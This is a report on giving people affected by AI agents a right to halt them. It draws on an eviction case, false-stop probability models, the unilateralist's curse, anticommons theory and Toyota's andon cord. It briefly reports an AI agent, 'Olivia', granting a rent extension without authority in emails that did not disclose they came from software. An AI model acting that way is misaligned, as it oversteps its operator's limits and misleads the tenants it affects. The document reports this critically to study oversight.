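# Stop authority over AI systems held by the people they affect

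## What a stop right is and who holds it

A stop right is a recognised power to suspend a system, or part of what it does, without first getting the operator's consent. Some stop rights are old and familiar, such as the right of anyone standing next to an escalator to press its red button. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) found that London's Metropolitan Railway in 1898 required gatekeepers as well as engine-drivers to carry small explosive charges, which they clipped to the rail to halt an oncoming train. Stop rights have become an issue again with AI because companies now let software send notices, move money and change records with little supervision, and the people affected mostly have no way to halt it. Giving them a stop right might make such systems safer, but it might also make them easy to disrupt, by mistake or on purpose.

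For example, a landlord might put an AI agent in charge of the rent. The agent reads the ledger, overlooks a payment and emails the tenant a notice to quit. A week later it sends another, for a different sum. The tenant can write back, call the leasing office and complain to the city, but she cannot halt the notices, or the court filing that comes after them, while somebody checks the ledger.

That tenant is invented, but the situation is close to real ones. AI adoption in property management rose from 20% in 2024 to 58% in 2025, according to an industry survey cited in the National Association of Realtors' *Generative AI for Property Managers*. MassLandlords, a landlords' association, warns in *Using AI Rental Forms Can Lead To Longer Evictions* that chatbots often produce notices to quit with missing or improper wording. In November 2026 a related error affected Laura Mack, a tenant in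 Raleigh, North Carolina, who owed about $4,000 in rent. Landymore (2026) reports in *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* that she received emails from her apartment complex asking when she could pay and then accepting 30 November. Days later she received an eviction notice, and the landlord removed her before that date. Mack says a leasing agent then told her that Olivia, the complex's AI agent, had written the emails and granted the extension by mistake. The emails carried the complex's name and did not indicate that software had written them. Mack went to court and was still fighting the eviction at the start of December, according to Hill (2026) in *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot*.

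By then, switching Olivia off would not have helped Mack. She needed someone to halt the eviction, which people were carrying out after the software's promise. A stop right is useful only if it covers the action that does the damage, which may be a step or two removed from the AI system.

The landlord in both stories is the operator, the person or organisation that runs a system and decides how to use it. The tenant is an affected person, someone whose safety, money, work or legal position the system can change, whether or not she uses it. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software, with little supervision of each step. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a language model determines the actions, their order and their number during the task, and one task may run to thousands of steps. Nobody can therefore give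 the tenant a list of the steps beforehand. Supervision varies, and an agent with low autonomy, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term, pauses often for approval. These pauses give the operator, but not the tenant, regular chances to halt it.

A person can be affected by an AI agent without being its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. If a landlord tells an agent to chase overdue rent, the user is the landlord, not the tenant who gets the notice, although she becomes a user if she writes to the agent about a leak. She may not know an agent is involved. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that most do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI.

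### Four powers that people confuse

A worker who walks away from a dangerous machine uses a real power, but the machine keeps running and the foreman may find someone else to work it. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court recognised an employee's right to refuse work that he reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. Refusing to work doesn't help the tenant, because the agent needs no work from her. She can withhold only her rent, and if she did, the agent would be correct to send her a notice.

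A stop right is a different power, the power to halt other people's work. The railway charges are a strict example. A driver who heard one explode had to stop, and if no further signal came, he had to treat the silence as a sign of danger.

A review trigger is a power to force an urgent, independent review of a problem. It falls between refusing and halting, since it does not by itself halt anything. California came close to creating one after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Its rules now guarantee any refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one. The recommendation goes to a colleague at the same company, so the review it prompts is hardly independent. An ordinary complaint is weaker still. Under the EU's AI Act, a person may complain to a supervising authority, which only has to take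 the complaint into account.

The last option is to ask a court or a regulator to halt the system. In Raleigh, a magistrate decides eviction cases after hearing the landlord and the tenant. The decision becomes final unless one of them appeals within ten calendar days, according to the City of Raleigh's *Evictions and Foreclosures*. If the tenant loses and doesn't leave, the sheriff will lock her out. The City of Raleigh's *Renters* page also lists bodies that inspect housing, investigate discrimination or enforce consumer law. How fast such a body can halt something depends on its statute. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must first petition a court. The environmental regulator may issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, where a lawsuit is impracticable. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground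 a whole type of aircraft with immediate effect.

These powers differ in what the system does between one person's objection and someone else's decision on it. Under a stop right, the system stops and the operator has to argue for restarting it, while under the other three it keeps running and the person who objects has to argue for a halt. For a tenant with a court date coming, that difference may matter more than the eventual ruling.

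### Operator, state or affected people

The argument for leaving the power with the operator is that it can see the logs, knows which other tasks depend on the agent and holds the passwords needed to cut the agent off. But the operator also earns money while the system runs, which gives it a reason to delay stopping it. Perez notes that a party that profits from continued operation may lack an incentive to interrupt it.

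Familiarity with a system can also mislead its operators. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, and staff attributed them to a common, long-standing problem with condensate in the pipes. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. Operators of AI agents know less about their systems than a chemical company knows about its plant, since a firm that deploys someone else's model cannot inspect it and has to rely on the provider's account.

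The state has no stake in the landlord's profits, and it can bind parties who would ignore a tenant. But it mostly acts after the harm, deals better with one large failure than with many small ones, and often waits for someone to bring a claim. Tenants in Pennsylvania complained that a property manager's AI-based platform was delaying repairs. In May 2025 the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Reaches Settlement with Property Management Company Regarding A.I.-Based Platform* (2025) announced $30,000 in restitution for them. Restitution helps tenants, but it does not get repairs done when they are needed.

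But the state can sometimes act quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two models from the AI company Anthropic, three days after one of them was released to the public. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access to the public model did not return until 1 July. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding.

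Affected people are the first to see the harm, and sometimes the only ones. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child, who can see smoke but has no account and no idea how the system works. However, affected people don't see what else the system is doing. Our tenant knows that her notice is wrong, but she doesn't know whether the same agent is also booking an electrician for the flat upstairs. If she could halt all of it, she might leave a neighbour without power.

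Perez examined 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms and found no stop in about 80% of them. The 241 stops comprised 76 decisions by private firms, such as a developer withdrawing a product, 58 orders from agencies, 41 from courts, 34 cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers and 32 technical cut-offs inside the system. None of these categories is a halt by the people harmed, who appear, if at all, as claimants in court or complainants to an agency. The 80% is not a failure rate for AI in general, because the database collects things that went wrong and is unlikely to include a halt that averted harm. The two language models that did the first round of coding also agreed on what had stopped the system in only about four cases out of five.

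### Insiders and outsiders

Most knowledge of how stop rights work in practice comes from workplaces. Assembly workers can pull an andon cord, which calls for help and can halt the line, oil rig workers have stop-work authority, and some safety representatives may suspend dangerous work. These people are affected insiders, meaning that the system can hurt them but they also help to run it. They know what normal operation looks like and can usually see what will happen if the work in front of them stops. Their coworkers know who stopped the work and will keep working alongside them, which discourages frivolous use and, where the boss resents lost output, justified use too.

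A stranger who receives a legal notice from an AI agent is an affected outsider. She does not help run the agent, has never seen it at work, and loses little or nothing if it stands idle for a day. Evidence that car factory workers use a stop right well therefore does not automatically apply to her, and this is the main limit on every workplace comparison. An outsider would probably misjudge hazards more often than a worker and have fewer reasons not to misuse the power.

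Outsiders do know some useful things, though. Escalator riders are outsiders, and the red button suits them because they can see the hazard and stopping is generally safe. Similarly, the tenant knows whether she paid, and on that one fact she may be better informed than the landlord, the agent and the company that built the system. This favours giving outsiders power over their own case before giving them power over the whole system.

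### Words for what can go wrong

At about five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee finally did, and McCluskey died ten days later. This was a missed stop, a hazard that nobody stopped although someone had the right to, as distinct from a hazard that nobody was able or entitled to stop. Of the 972 unstopped incidents in Perez's data, 340 had an available stop that nobody used. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the technology or the legal authority for it was absent. A new stop right addresses incidents of this second kind but may do little about missed stops.

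A false stop is a stop made when no hazard justified it, as when a passenger pulls a train alarm for a joke, or a tenant in good faith blocks a notice that turns out to be correct. Brittleness is the loss of a system's useful service through false, strategic or badly timed stops, including harm done by the stop itself. A tenant who owes the money and halts every notice to gain another month adds to brittleness. Washington's transit authority once left its escalator stop buttons unpublicised because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled her.

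The damage from a false stop depends largely on its scope. A stop can suspend one action, one person's case, one type of action or the whole system. For the rent agent, these would be a single notice, everything concerning one tenant, all notices to quit, or the whole agent.

It also depends on the safe state, the condition a stop leaves the system in, chosen so that the stop itself does no harm. The disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013 shows what can happen without one. Firefighters put out a fire in the locomotive of a parked oil train and shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying the air brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled downhill into the town, where fire and explosions killed forty-seven people. A safe state for the rent agent might freeze notices and the deadlines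 they trigger but let repair requests through.

Three further terms concern what follows a stop. The responder is the person who must answer a stop or a call for help within a set time, such as a leasing manager who has until the next working day to check the ledger. The adjudicator is an independent body that decides whether a disputed stop stands, such as a housing tribunal that rules on the notice. The restart rule specifies the condition for resuming work and who decides whether the operator has met it. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, it set no date for the aircraft's return. The order ended about twenty months later, once the agency had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again.

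### What would count as evidence of safety

Counts of stops are hard to interpret. They could rise because there are more hazards, because people are more cautious about the same hazards, or because more people are playing with the button. Recorded hazards can also rise simply because a new right prompts people to report what they used to put up with.

Better evidence would measure harm per unit of use, such as injuries per million escalator rides or wrongful evictions per thousand notices. It would compare places that introduced the right with similar places that did not over the same period, and someone other than the operator or the stop holders would do the counting. It would also count the service lost to false stops and any injuries the stops caused. A stop right makes a system safer if total harm, including those injuries, falls. Two people could accept the same figures and still disagree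 about whether the gain is worth the lost service.

The Boston escalator case falls far short of this. After McCluskey's death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator caught a second rider, and this time it was stopped within about two minutes. The contrast is encouraging, but it rests on one incident before the campaign and one after, with a different crowd in the station. The campaign also didn't change anyone's rights. Riders could already press the button in February, so the comparison can at most show the effect of telling people about a power they already had.

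## What theory predicts when more people can stop a system

Dozens of riders on a busy escalator can press the stop button, so one may notice a hazard that another overlooks. Each extra rider also might press it by mistake. Elementary probability shows how fast the chances of catching a hazard and of a mistaken stop grow with the number of riders.

### When one person is enough

In a hypothetical packing plant, each of N workers on a shift can stop the conveyor. Each worker has a probability h of noticing a hazard and stopping the line if there is one, and a much smaller probability f of stopping it if there isn't. We assume for now that the workers judge independently, so one worker's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

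A hazard gets past them only if all of them miss it. One worker misses it with probability 1 − h, and all N miss it with probability (1 − h)^N, so the chance that somebody stops the line is

1 − (1 − h)^N

By the same reasoning, the chance of a false stop on a shift without a hazard is

1 − (1 − f)^N

As a hypothetical example, suppose h is 0.3 and f is 0.002, or one false stop per worker in 500 hazard-free shifts. Suppose also that a hazard arises in 1% of shifts. A lone worker would stop only 30% of hazards. Twenty workers would stop 99.9% of them and would make a false stop in 3.9% of hazard-free shifts.

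Because hazards are rare, that 3.9% is enough to make most stops false alarms. Out of 10,000 shifts, 100 have a hazard, and the 20 workers stop the line in practically all of those. They also stop it in about 390 of the 9,900 shifts without a hazard. Only about one stop in five is justified, and a supervisor who finds nothing wrong four times out of five may start to respond less urgently.

| Who can stop the line | Hazards stopped | Hazard-free shifts with a false stop | Share of stops that are justified |
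|---|---|---|---|
| 1 worker | 30% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Any of 5 | 83% | 1.0% | 46% |
| Any of 20 | 99.9% | 3.9% | 20% |
| Any of 100 | over 99.9% | 18% | 5% |
| Any of 1,000 | over 99.9% | 86% | 1% |
| Any 2 of 20 together | 99.2% | 0.07% | 93% |

The right to stop a system can be worth having even when most stops are unjustified. If the hazard would take off someone's hand and a false stop interrupts packing for five minutes, four false stops for each justified one are acceptable. A more useful measure than the share of justified stops is how many false stops additional holders cause for each additional hazard they stop. Over 10,000 shifts, going from one worker with the right to 20 stops about 70 more hazards and causes about 370 more false stops, or roughly five per hazard. Going from 20 to 100 causes about 1,400 more false stops but stops almost no more hazards, because 20 workers already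 catch nearly all of them. That works out to some 18,000 false stops for each additional hazard.

### When two people must agree

One remedy is to stop the line only when two workers want it stopped. To get the new probability, subtract the cases in which exactly one worker acts:

1 − (1 − h)^N − Nh(1 − h)^(N−1)

With 20 workers, this rule still stops 99.2% of hazards. False stops drop to 0.07% of hazard-free shifts, and about 93% of stops are justified. The rule works because two unrelated mistakes seldom happen on the same shift, whereas all 20 workers can notice the same real hazard.

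In a group of 1,000, however, at least two people would make a mistake on 59% of shifts, so the number required has to grow with the group. Requiring ten of the 1,000 would reduce false stops to about one in 22,000 hazard-free shifts.

A harder problem with requiring two people to object is that the second may be unable to see the hazard. A tenant may be the only one who knows she paid her rent, so a rule that two tenants must object would leave her unable to stop the system. A man caught in an escalator also doesn't have time to wait for a second person.

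### How industrial plants handle it

Designers of chemical plants and oil platforms face the same choice, with sensors in place of workers. Safety systems there can shut equipment down automatically, or "trip" it. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes the usual method, K-out-of-N voting, in which K of the N inputs must signal danger before the system acts. One-out-of-two voting trips the plant if either sensor signals danger, and two-out-of-three voting trips it if any two of the three do. Under two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems generally and IEC 61511 for the process industries, the design depends partly on how reliable the safety function must be.

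IEC 61511 also requires designers to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips, or false stops. Ye (2020) writes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that safety engineers often overlook this requirement because they concentrate on failure on demand, the equivalent of a missed stop. Ye gives formulas for both. Suppose each sensor trips falsely at a rate λ and a repair takes time D. If either of two sensors can stop the system alone (one-out-of-two voting), the rate of false stops is 2λ. If two of three sensors must agree (two-out-of-three voting), the rate is 6(1 − β)²λ²D + βλ, where β is the share of false trips in which a common cause trips all the sensors at once.

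The table applies the formulas to an imaginary sensor that trips falsely once in ten years and develops a hidden fault once in 50 years that would stop it from tripping in an emergency. Technicians test the sensor yearly and repair it within three days of a false trip. A tenth of the faults of each kind have a common cause.

| Voting | Fails in an emergency | Trips falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 time in 100 | every 10 years |
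| One-out-of-two | 1 time in 900 | every 5 years |
| Two-out-of-two | 1 time in 50 | about every 100 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 1 time in 750 | about every 100 years |

Two-out-of-three voting among sensors comes close to the best result on both counts. It would work poorly with three people, because a working sensor nearly always detects its target, while our workers notice a hazard only 30% of the time. If a stop required at least two of three such workers, they would act on only 22% of hazards, compared with 30% for one worker alone.

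False trips can reduce safety as well as output. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* notes that fail-safe design may, as a side effect, interrupt normal operation at the wrong moment. Ye adds that operators who lose trust in a system may bypass it, temporarily or for good, and that every restart is another chance for human error. A landlord tired of false stops might likewise move his notices to software that the tenants cannot halt.

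### Shared blind spots and shared rumours

All the figures for workers so far assume independence, but engineers have found that even machines fail less independently than designers suppose. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations for components of the same kind that had failed from the same cause. The field data suggested that such common-cause failures made up 11% to 20% of dangerous failures, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a standard data handbook. Among fire dampers, 23 of 44 dangerous failures belonged to common-cause events. The share also varied widely between installations, and for some equipment, some sites had no common-cause events.

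These were failures to act, so the equivalent among people is a blind spot they all share. For example, tenants who all check their balance on the landlord's website will all miss an error in the ledger behind it. If 15% of hazards are invisible to everyone, at most 85% can be stopped, however many people have the authority to stop the system and even if the first formula gives a higher figure.

Rumours make false stops more common. Suppose that on one hazard-free shift in 100, a false story about a gas leak spreads through the packing plant, and each worker finds it as convincing as a real hazard. Under the two-of-20 rule, false stops rise from 0.07% to about 1.1% of hazard-free shifts, and the share of justified stops falls from 93% to just under half. Requiring five workers to agree would barely help, because workers would support a stop as readily over the rumour as over a real leak.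 Only someone with different evidence, such as a responder carrying a gas meter, could tell the two apart.

### The unilateralist's curse

The same arithmetic applies when several people can each start a project. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, one decides in favour, and the planet cools. In the paper's model, each agent estimates a project's true value to everyone, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the project is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the errors below zero. A single agent would go ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

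In the model, the problem is that the most optimistic person decides for everyone else, even though nobody is selfish or biased. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) starts from a parallel with auctions, where the winner may have paid too much.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one person can block a project. If each person can stop a system alone, the most pessimistic of them decides whether it runs, just as the most optimistic decides when each can launch it alone. Their example is the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld promised to release if everything in the world wept for him. He remained dead because one giantess refused.

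The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't favour stops over launches. They differ mostly in how easily people can undo them. Bostrom and colleagues find that the unilateralist's curse is worse when an act is irreversible. People can restart a conveyor in minutes, but nobody can recall the formula for a biological weapon once it is released. Norway's older railway signals, as Lundteigen describes them, follow this logic. Two controllers must agree before a signal turns green, but either one can cancel the green light alone.

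That case for single-person stops fails when the stop itself does lasting damage. At Lac-Mégantic, firefighters shut down one locomotive, and once the train had rolled downhill, restarting the locomotive could not have undone the damage. The case also weakens when a stop lasts until the person who made it relents, since that is in effect a veto. A stop that lasts until an adjudicator reviews it is closer to a delay.

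The source of the holder's information also matters. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, everyone estimates the same quantity with random error, so a lone dissenter is probably wrong. But a tenant with a rent receipt has better evidence than anyone else about whether she paid, and outvoting her would discard it. The curse seems a much stronger objection to letting one tenant halt the whole agent because she thinks it is unsafe than to letting her halt a notice sent to her because she has paid.

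Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a majority vote and having each person set a higher threshold for acting alone. In one version of their model, the best threshold is an apparent benefit of 0.54 standard deviations with two agents and 1 standard deviation with four. For a stop holder, this means asking whether they would still stop the system if everyone else had looked and seen no problem. Asking this prevents some false stops, but it could also lead a whole crowd to walk past a man caught in an escalator because each person is reassured by the others' calm.

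*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people are wrong to treat the unilateralist's curse as a problem for every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents could manage the curse without communicating, though these agents would typically need at least a rough idea of how many others could act. The tenant might not even know that her neighbours have the right to stop the system.

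Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes up the original paper's concession that conformity might not have served people well in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember. They also accept that more conformity would make things worse where other pressures already hold people back, as may be the case in a workplace where people are afraid to stop the line.

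They leave open who should vote. If two of the three agents able to carry out a project favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it, they think a vote among everyone affected might be morally preferable. This supports giving affected people a collective say, rather than giving each person the power to stop a system alone.

### Many vetoes and idle systems

A person who can halt a shared system can also keep everyone else from using it. The legal scholar Michael Heller called a resource an anticommons when many people can each block its use. It is the reverse of a common pasture, where nobody can stop others from grazing. Heller's example was Moscow after 1990, where buildings stood empty while kiosks crowded the streets outside, because anyone who wanted to use a building needed permission from several parties.

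*Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) models the idea as a village car park where drivers need a ticket from every owner, and each owner sets a price independently. If drivers would fill Q₀ spaces when parking is free, n owners reduce the number of cars to Q₀/(n + 1).

Suppose 120 cars would use a car park if parking were free and none would if it cost $12, with demand falling evenly in between. A single owner charges $6, and 60 cars bring in $360. If there are two owners and every driver must pay both, each charges $4, and 40 cars bring in $320. Nineteen owners charge only 60 cents each, but parking then costs $11.40, and six cars bring in about $68. Each owner ignores the customers that her price loses for the others, so the car park's value approaches zero as the number of owners grows.

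The model treats every parked car as a gain, so it counts any exclusion as a loss. But stop rights exist because some uses of a system do damage, which the model leaves out. Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that environmental authorities with the power to refuse development have prevented some that was harmful as well as some that was worthwhile. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge (2015)* calls the model incorrect even in conventional economic terms and denies that an anticommons in physical objects is always tragic.

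The parties could also bargain. Buchanan and Yoon recognise that the owners would all earn more if they agreed on a single price of $6 and shared it, but assume that something makes such contracts impracticable. Twenty tenants and a landlord could perhaps meet in a room to bargain, but a thousand tenants could not. Bargaining over stop rights also has a particular drawback, because a person who can charge for allowing a restart has a reason to stop systems that are not dangerous. And some holders won't sell at any price, like the "genuine zealot" whom Buchanan and Yoon mention.

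A time limit shrinks this problem. If a stop costs the landlord $200 a day and lapses after two days unless an adjudicator upholds it, he would pay no more than $400 to have it lifted. Requiring a reason also helps. Buchanan and Yoon note that permit offices, unlike the owners in their model, may have authority to refuse only with cause.

Narrowing what each person can stop helps more than either. If each of 1,000 tenants can halt only her own notices, there is one holder per case and no anticommons. With f at 0.002 per day, about two tenants (0.2%) would wrongly halt their own notices on a typical day. If each tenant could halt the whole agent, it would stop on 86% of hazard-free days.

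Narrow scope gives weaker protection against errors that affect everyone. If the agent misreads the entire ledger and 30% of tenants spot the error, the other 70% still receive their notices. Letting ten separate objections suspend all notices would restore most of that protection, and independent mistakes would rarely produce ten objections on the same day.

### Who bears the cost of stopping

The formulas treat h and f as fixed, like the properties of a sensor. People adjust both to what a stop will cost them.

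Let q be the probability that the system is about to do harm, H the size of the harm and C the cost of a stop. If a stop would prevent the harm, it is worth making when q is greater than C/H. For example, if a wrongful eviction does $10,000 of damage and pausing the notice costs $200, a pause is worth making whenever the chance of error is above 2%.

But the people who decide whether to stop the system don't bear both costs in full. A tenant who bears the $10,000 in damage and none of the $200 cost of stopping gains by stopping on the slightest suspicion, and one who owes the rent gains by stopping even when she knows the notice is correct. The landlord bears the $200, but if many tenants never sue, he might expect to pay only $1,000 of the damage. He would then wait until the chance of error passed 20%, ten times the proper threshold. On this account, affected people stop the system too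 often and operators stop it too seldom. Neither side has the right incentives, which is the case for an adjudicator.

In theory, charging the tenant for false stops would correct her threshold for stopping the system. But a fee that a landlord would hardly notice might keep a poor tenant from using the right at all.

Fear of reprisal reverses the first of these predictions. Suppose the tenant expects the landlord to refuse to renew her lease if she stops a notice, and she values that loss at $3,000. She will then stop a notice only if the chance of error exceeds 30%, which makes her more reluctant to stop it than the landlord is. Surveys and interviews could show whether real stop holders are this afraid.

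Reprisal can also make missed stops more likely as the number of holders grows. If all the tenants can see a hazard that would cost each of them $10,000, one stop protects everybody, but whoever makes it suffers the $3,000 reprisal. Each tenant therefore has a reason to wait for a neighbour to act, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. In the standard solution, where all the tenants behave alike and none could do better by changing strategy alone, someone acts 91% of the time if there are two tenants and 72% of the time if there are 20.

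### Results that would refute the theory

If the people who can stop a system act independently, adding more of them to a small group should prevent many missed stops, but as the group grows, further additions should mostly produce false stops. This can be tested in car factories where workers can pull an andon cord to stop the line. If a high share of pulls in a large plant were justified, that would mean either that workers make far fewer mistakes than the example assumes or that something other than individual judgement restrains them.

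Requiring two people to agree on a stop should cut false stops about fiftyfold in a group of 20 like the one above. If the drop is much smaller, rumours or other shared causes are probably behind the false stops, and raising the number required would be the wrong fix.

If the incentive argument is right, outsiders should make more false stops per person than workers, who must explain themselves to a supervisor. If passengers or tenants are no more careless with the power than employees, the argument is missing something important, perhaps embarrassment or ordinary decency.

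The anticommons argument implies that service should decline as more people gain a veto over the same system, but not when each person can halt only their own case. Evidence that systems with many vetoes run as smoothly as systems with one would count against the argument.

Protecting people from reprisal should lead to more stops, including some based on weaker evidence, because people would no longer wait until they were nearly certain. If stops don't increase where the protection is real and people know about it, then fear of reprisal wasn't what held them back.

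## Factory records: the andon cord

Toyota has let its workers stop the assembly line for decades and its plants still run, even though the arithmetic of false stops suggests that a car plant would hardly ever run if thousands of people had that power, as they may. The device they use is the andon, named after a Japanese paper lantern because it lights a lamp. According to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026), the first known one stood on an engine machining line at the company's Koromo plant, probably in the 1950s, and may have had a button instead of a cord. A worker who was running late pressed it, and a yellow lamp came on. If the team hadn't caught up by a set point, the lamp turned red and the line stopped.

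### From the pull to the stop

At Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, a rope runs along each line just above the workers' heads. Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* quotes the plant's virtual tour on how it works. A worker pulls the rope if she has trouble with a part, sees a defect, needs help or can't finish within the takt time, the interval between one car and the next (55 seconds at Georgetown). Pulling it lights her workstation number on a board and plays a tune. Her team leader, an experienced colleague in charge of a few workers, checks the board and goes to her.

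Meanwhile the line keeps moving. If the two of them solve the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again, the lamp goes back to green and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise the line halts at the fixed position, the point where a job ends. The leader may have only 5 to 30 seconds before that happens, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory*, which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. After a stop, the problem passes up the hierarchy, and the plant manager can eventually come to the spot, according to The Systems Thinker's *Pulling the Andon Cord*.

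The line stops without anyone's approval unless a leader acts to prevent it. As with the railway charges of 1898, the lack of a response is treated as danger. But the worker who pulled the cord doesn't control the second pull, so someone senior to her can use it to cancel the stop before the problem is solved.

According to Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line*, Toyota used the fixed position to give the supervisor time to help and to keep the workstations in step. A halt in the middle of a job might leave a worker at another station with a half-tightened bolt, which she could easily forget when the line restarted. The fixed position is therefore the assembly line's safe state. Waiting for the fixed position does no harm when the problem is a loose clip, but a worker whose sleeve has caught in the conveyor needs an emergency stop that works at once.

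A stop doesn't immediately spread through the plant either. A long assembly line is divided into segments with a few spare cars between them. When one segment stops, the next can keep working on those cars, and the one before can keep going until the buffer between them is full. Liker and Meier put these buffers at no more than about 10 minutes of work in total, or roughly ten cars.

Suppose a line has four segments and each stops for 1.5% of the shift, never at the same time as another. Without buffers, every stop halts all four segments and the plant loses 6% of its output, compared with about 1.5% if the buffers are large enough to absorb every stop. Plants that follow Toyota's method still keep buffers small because, as Miller explains, larger ones would hide problems. Even a brief stop loses more production time than its own length, because the stations restart one after another, like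 cars at a green light.

### Counting the pulls

The best-known figures come from the BBC. Schifferes (2007), in *The triumph of lean production*, reported that workers at Georgetown pulled the cord 2,000 times a week and workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. He gave no source for either number.

Two other accounts put Georgetown's figure far higher. Tierney's *Detroit News* article, *Big Three play catch-up to Toyota plant prowess*, reported 2,500 pulls a shift. The article is dated 22 February 2004 in a link that the forum user NFS4 (2004) posted with an extract. Toyota's virtual tour gave an average of 5,000 pulls a day. The two figures agree if the plant ran two shifts, and both may come from the same Toyota count. Tierney also visited a General Motors plant in Oshawa, Ontario, where a supervisor said there had once been 17 pulls a day and the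 target was now six. She pointed out that such a target might encourage workers to look less carefully for faults.

| Plant | Pulls as reported | Pulls in a five-day week | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota, Georgetown | 2,500 a shift | 25,000, with two shifts a day | Tierney |
| Toyota, Georgetown | 5,000 a day | 25,000 | Toyota's tour, quoted by Miller |
| Toyota, Georgetown | 2,000 a week | 2,000 | Schifferes |
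| General Motors, Oshawa | 17 a day, later a target of 6 | 85, later a target of 30 | Tierney |
| Ford, Dearborn | 2 a week | 2 | Schifferes |

The three Georgetown figures cannot all describe the same thing. The highest is about 2.5 pulls per car built, and the lowest is one pull for every five cars. Pulls may have fallen after 2004, or the BBC's number may cover only part of the plant. Schifferes may also have written "a week" for a figure Toyota counted by the shift or the day, which would explain most of the gap, but this is a guess.

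On either figure, Toyota's workers pulled the cord at least a thousand times as often as Ford's. But the comparison is fair only if a pull had the same effect at both plants. If a pull at Dearborn stopped the line outright, workers there had good reason to save it for emergencies.

For stop rights, how long the line stood still matters more than how often workers pulled the cord. Tierney reported that stoppages at Georgetown totaled six to eight minutes a shift. Spread over 2,500 pulls, that is less than a fifth of a second each, so the great majority of pulls cannot have stopped the line. If a typical stop lasted 30 seconds, about one pull in 180 caused one. This is the best evidence from factories that people can use a stop right constantly without making a system brittle, as long as someone responds at once. But it is a single figure from one plant, and it probably came from Toyota.

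The result doesn't contradict the false-stop formulas, which treat every objection as a stop. Georgetown had around 6,000 employees in the 1990s, so the higher figure means nearly one pull per person per shift. That is hundreds of times the rate of mistaken stops assumed for the packing plant. Nobody seems to have published the share of pulls that were justified. Toyota has little reason to track it, because a needless pull usually means only a short walk for a team leader.

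Many of the people who publish these numbers also teach or sell Toyota's methods, including Miller and Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog. None of them compares similar plants with and without a cord. The evidence is also mostly about the quality of the cars. The worker in Tierney's article pulled the cord over a blocked hole that would have left a car with a rattle, and the worker in Schifferes's article pulled it over a seat-belt fitting, but neither problem endangered the worker.

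### The cost of an answer

The most detailed research on team leaders comes from NUMMI, a joint venture between Toyota and General Motors in Fremont, California, which Toyota ran from day to day. Adler (1996), in *Teams at NUMMI*, found one leader for every five to seven workers. Leaders were hourly employees and union members who earned an extra 60 cents an hour. The company expected them to spend about 40% of their time on the line, filling in for people who were absent or temporarily working elsewhere, and the rest helping workers in difficulty, training new ones and doing other duties.

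For a team of six workers and a leader on a 40-hour week, this means paying for 24 hours of the leader's time away from the line, nearly 9% of the team's paid hours. At the full production wage of $15.46 an hour in the plant's 1991 contract, plus the premium, this costs about $385 a week. Only part of that cost is due to the cord, since the plant would need someone to train workers and record attendance anyway.

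The lines would lose far more time if no one answered the pulls. If each of Georgetown's 2,500 pulls had stopped a line for 30 seconds, the stops would have totaled nearly 21 hours a shift. The plant needed only about 15 hours of running time, across all its lines, to build a shift's worth of cars. Liker and Meier therefore advise companies to have people ready to respond before letting workers stop the line.

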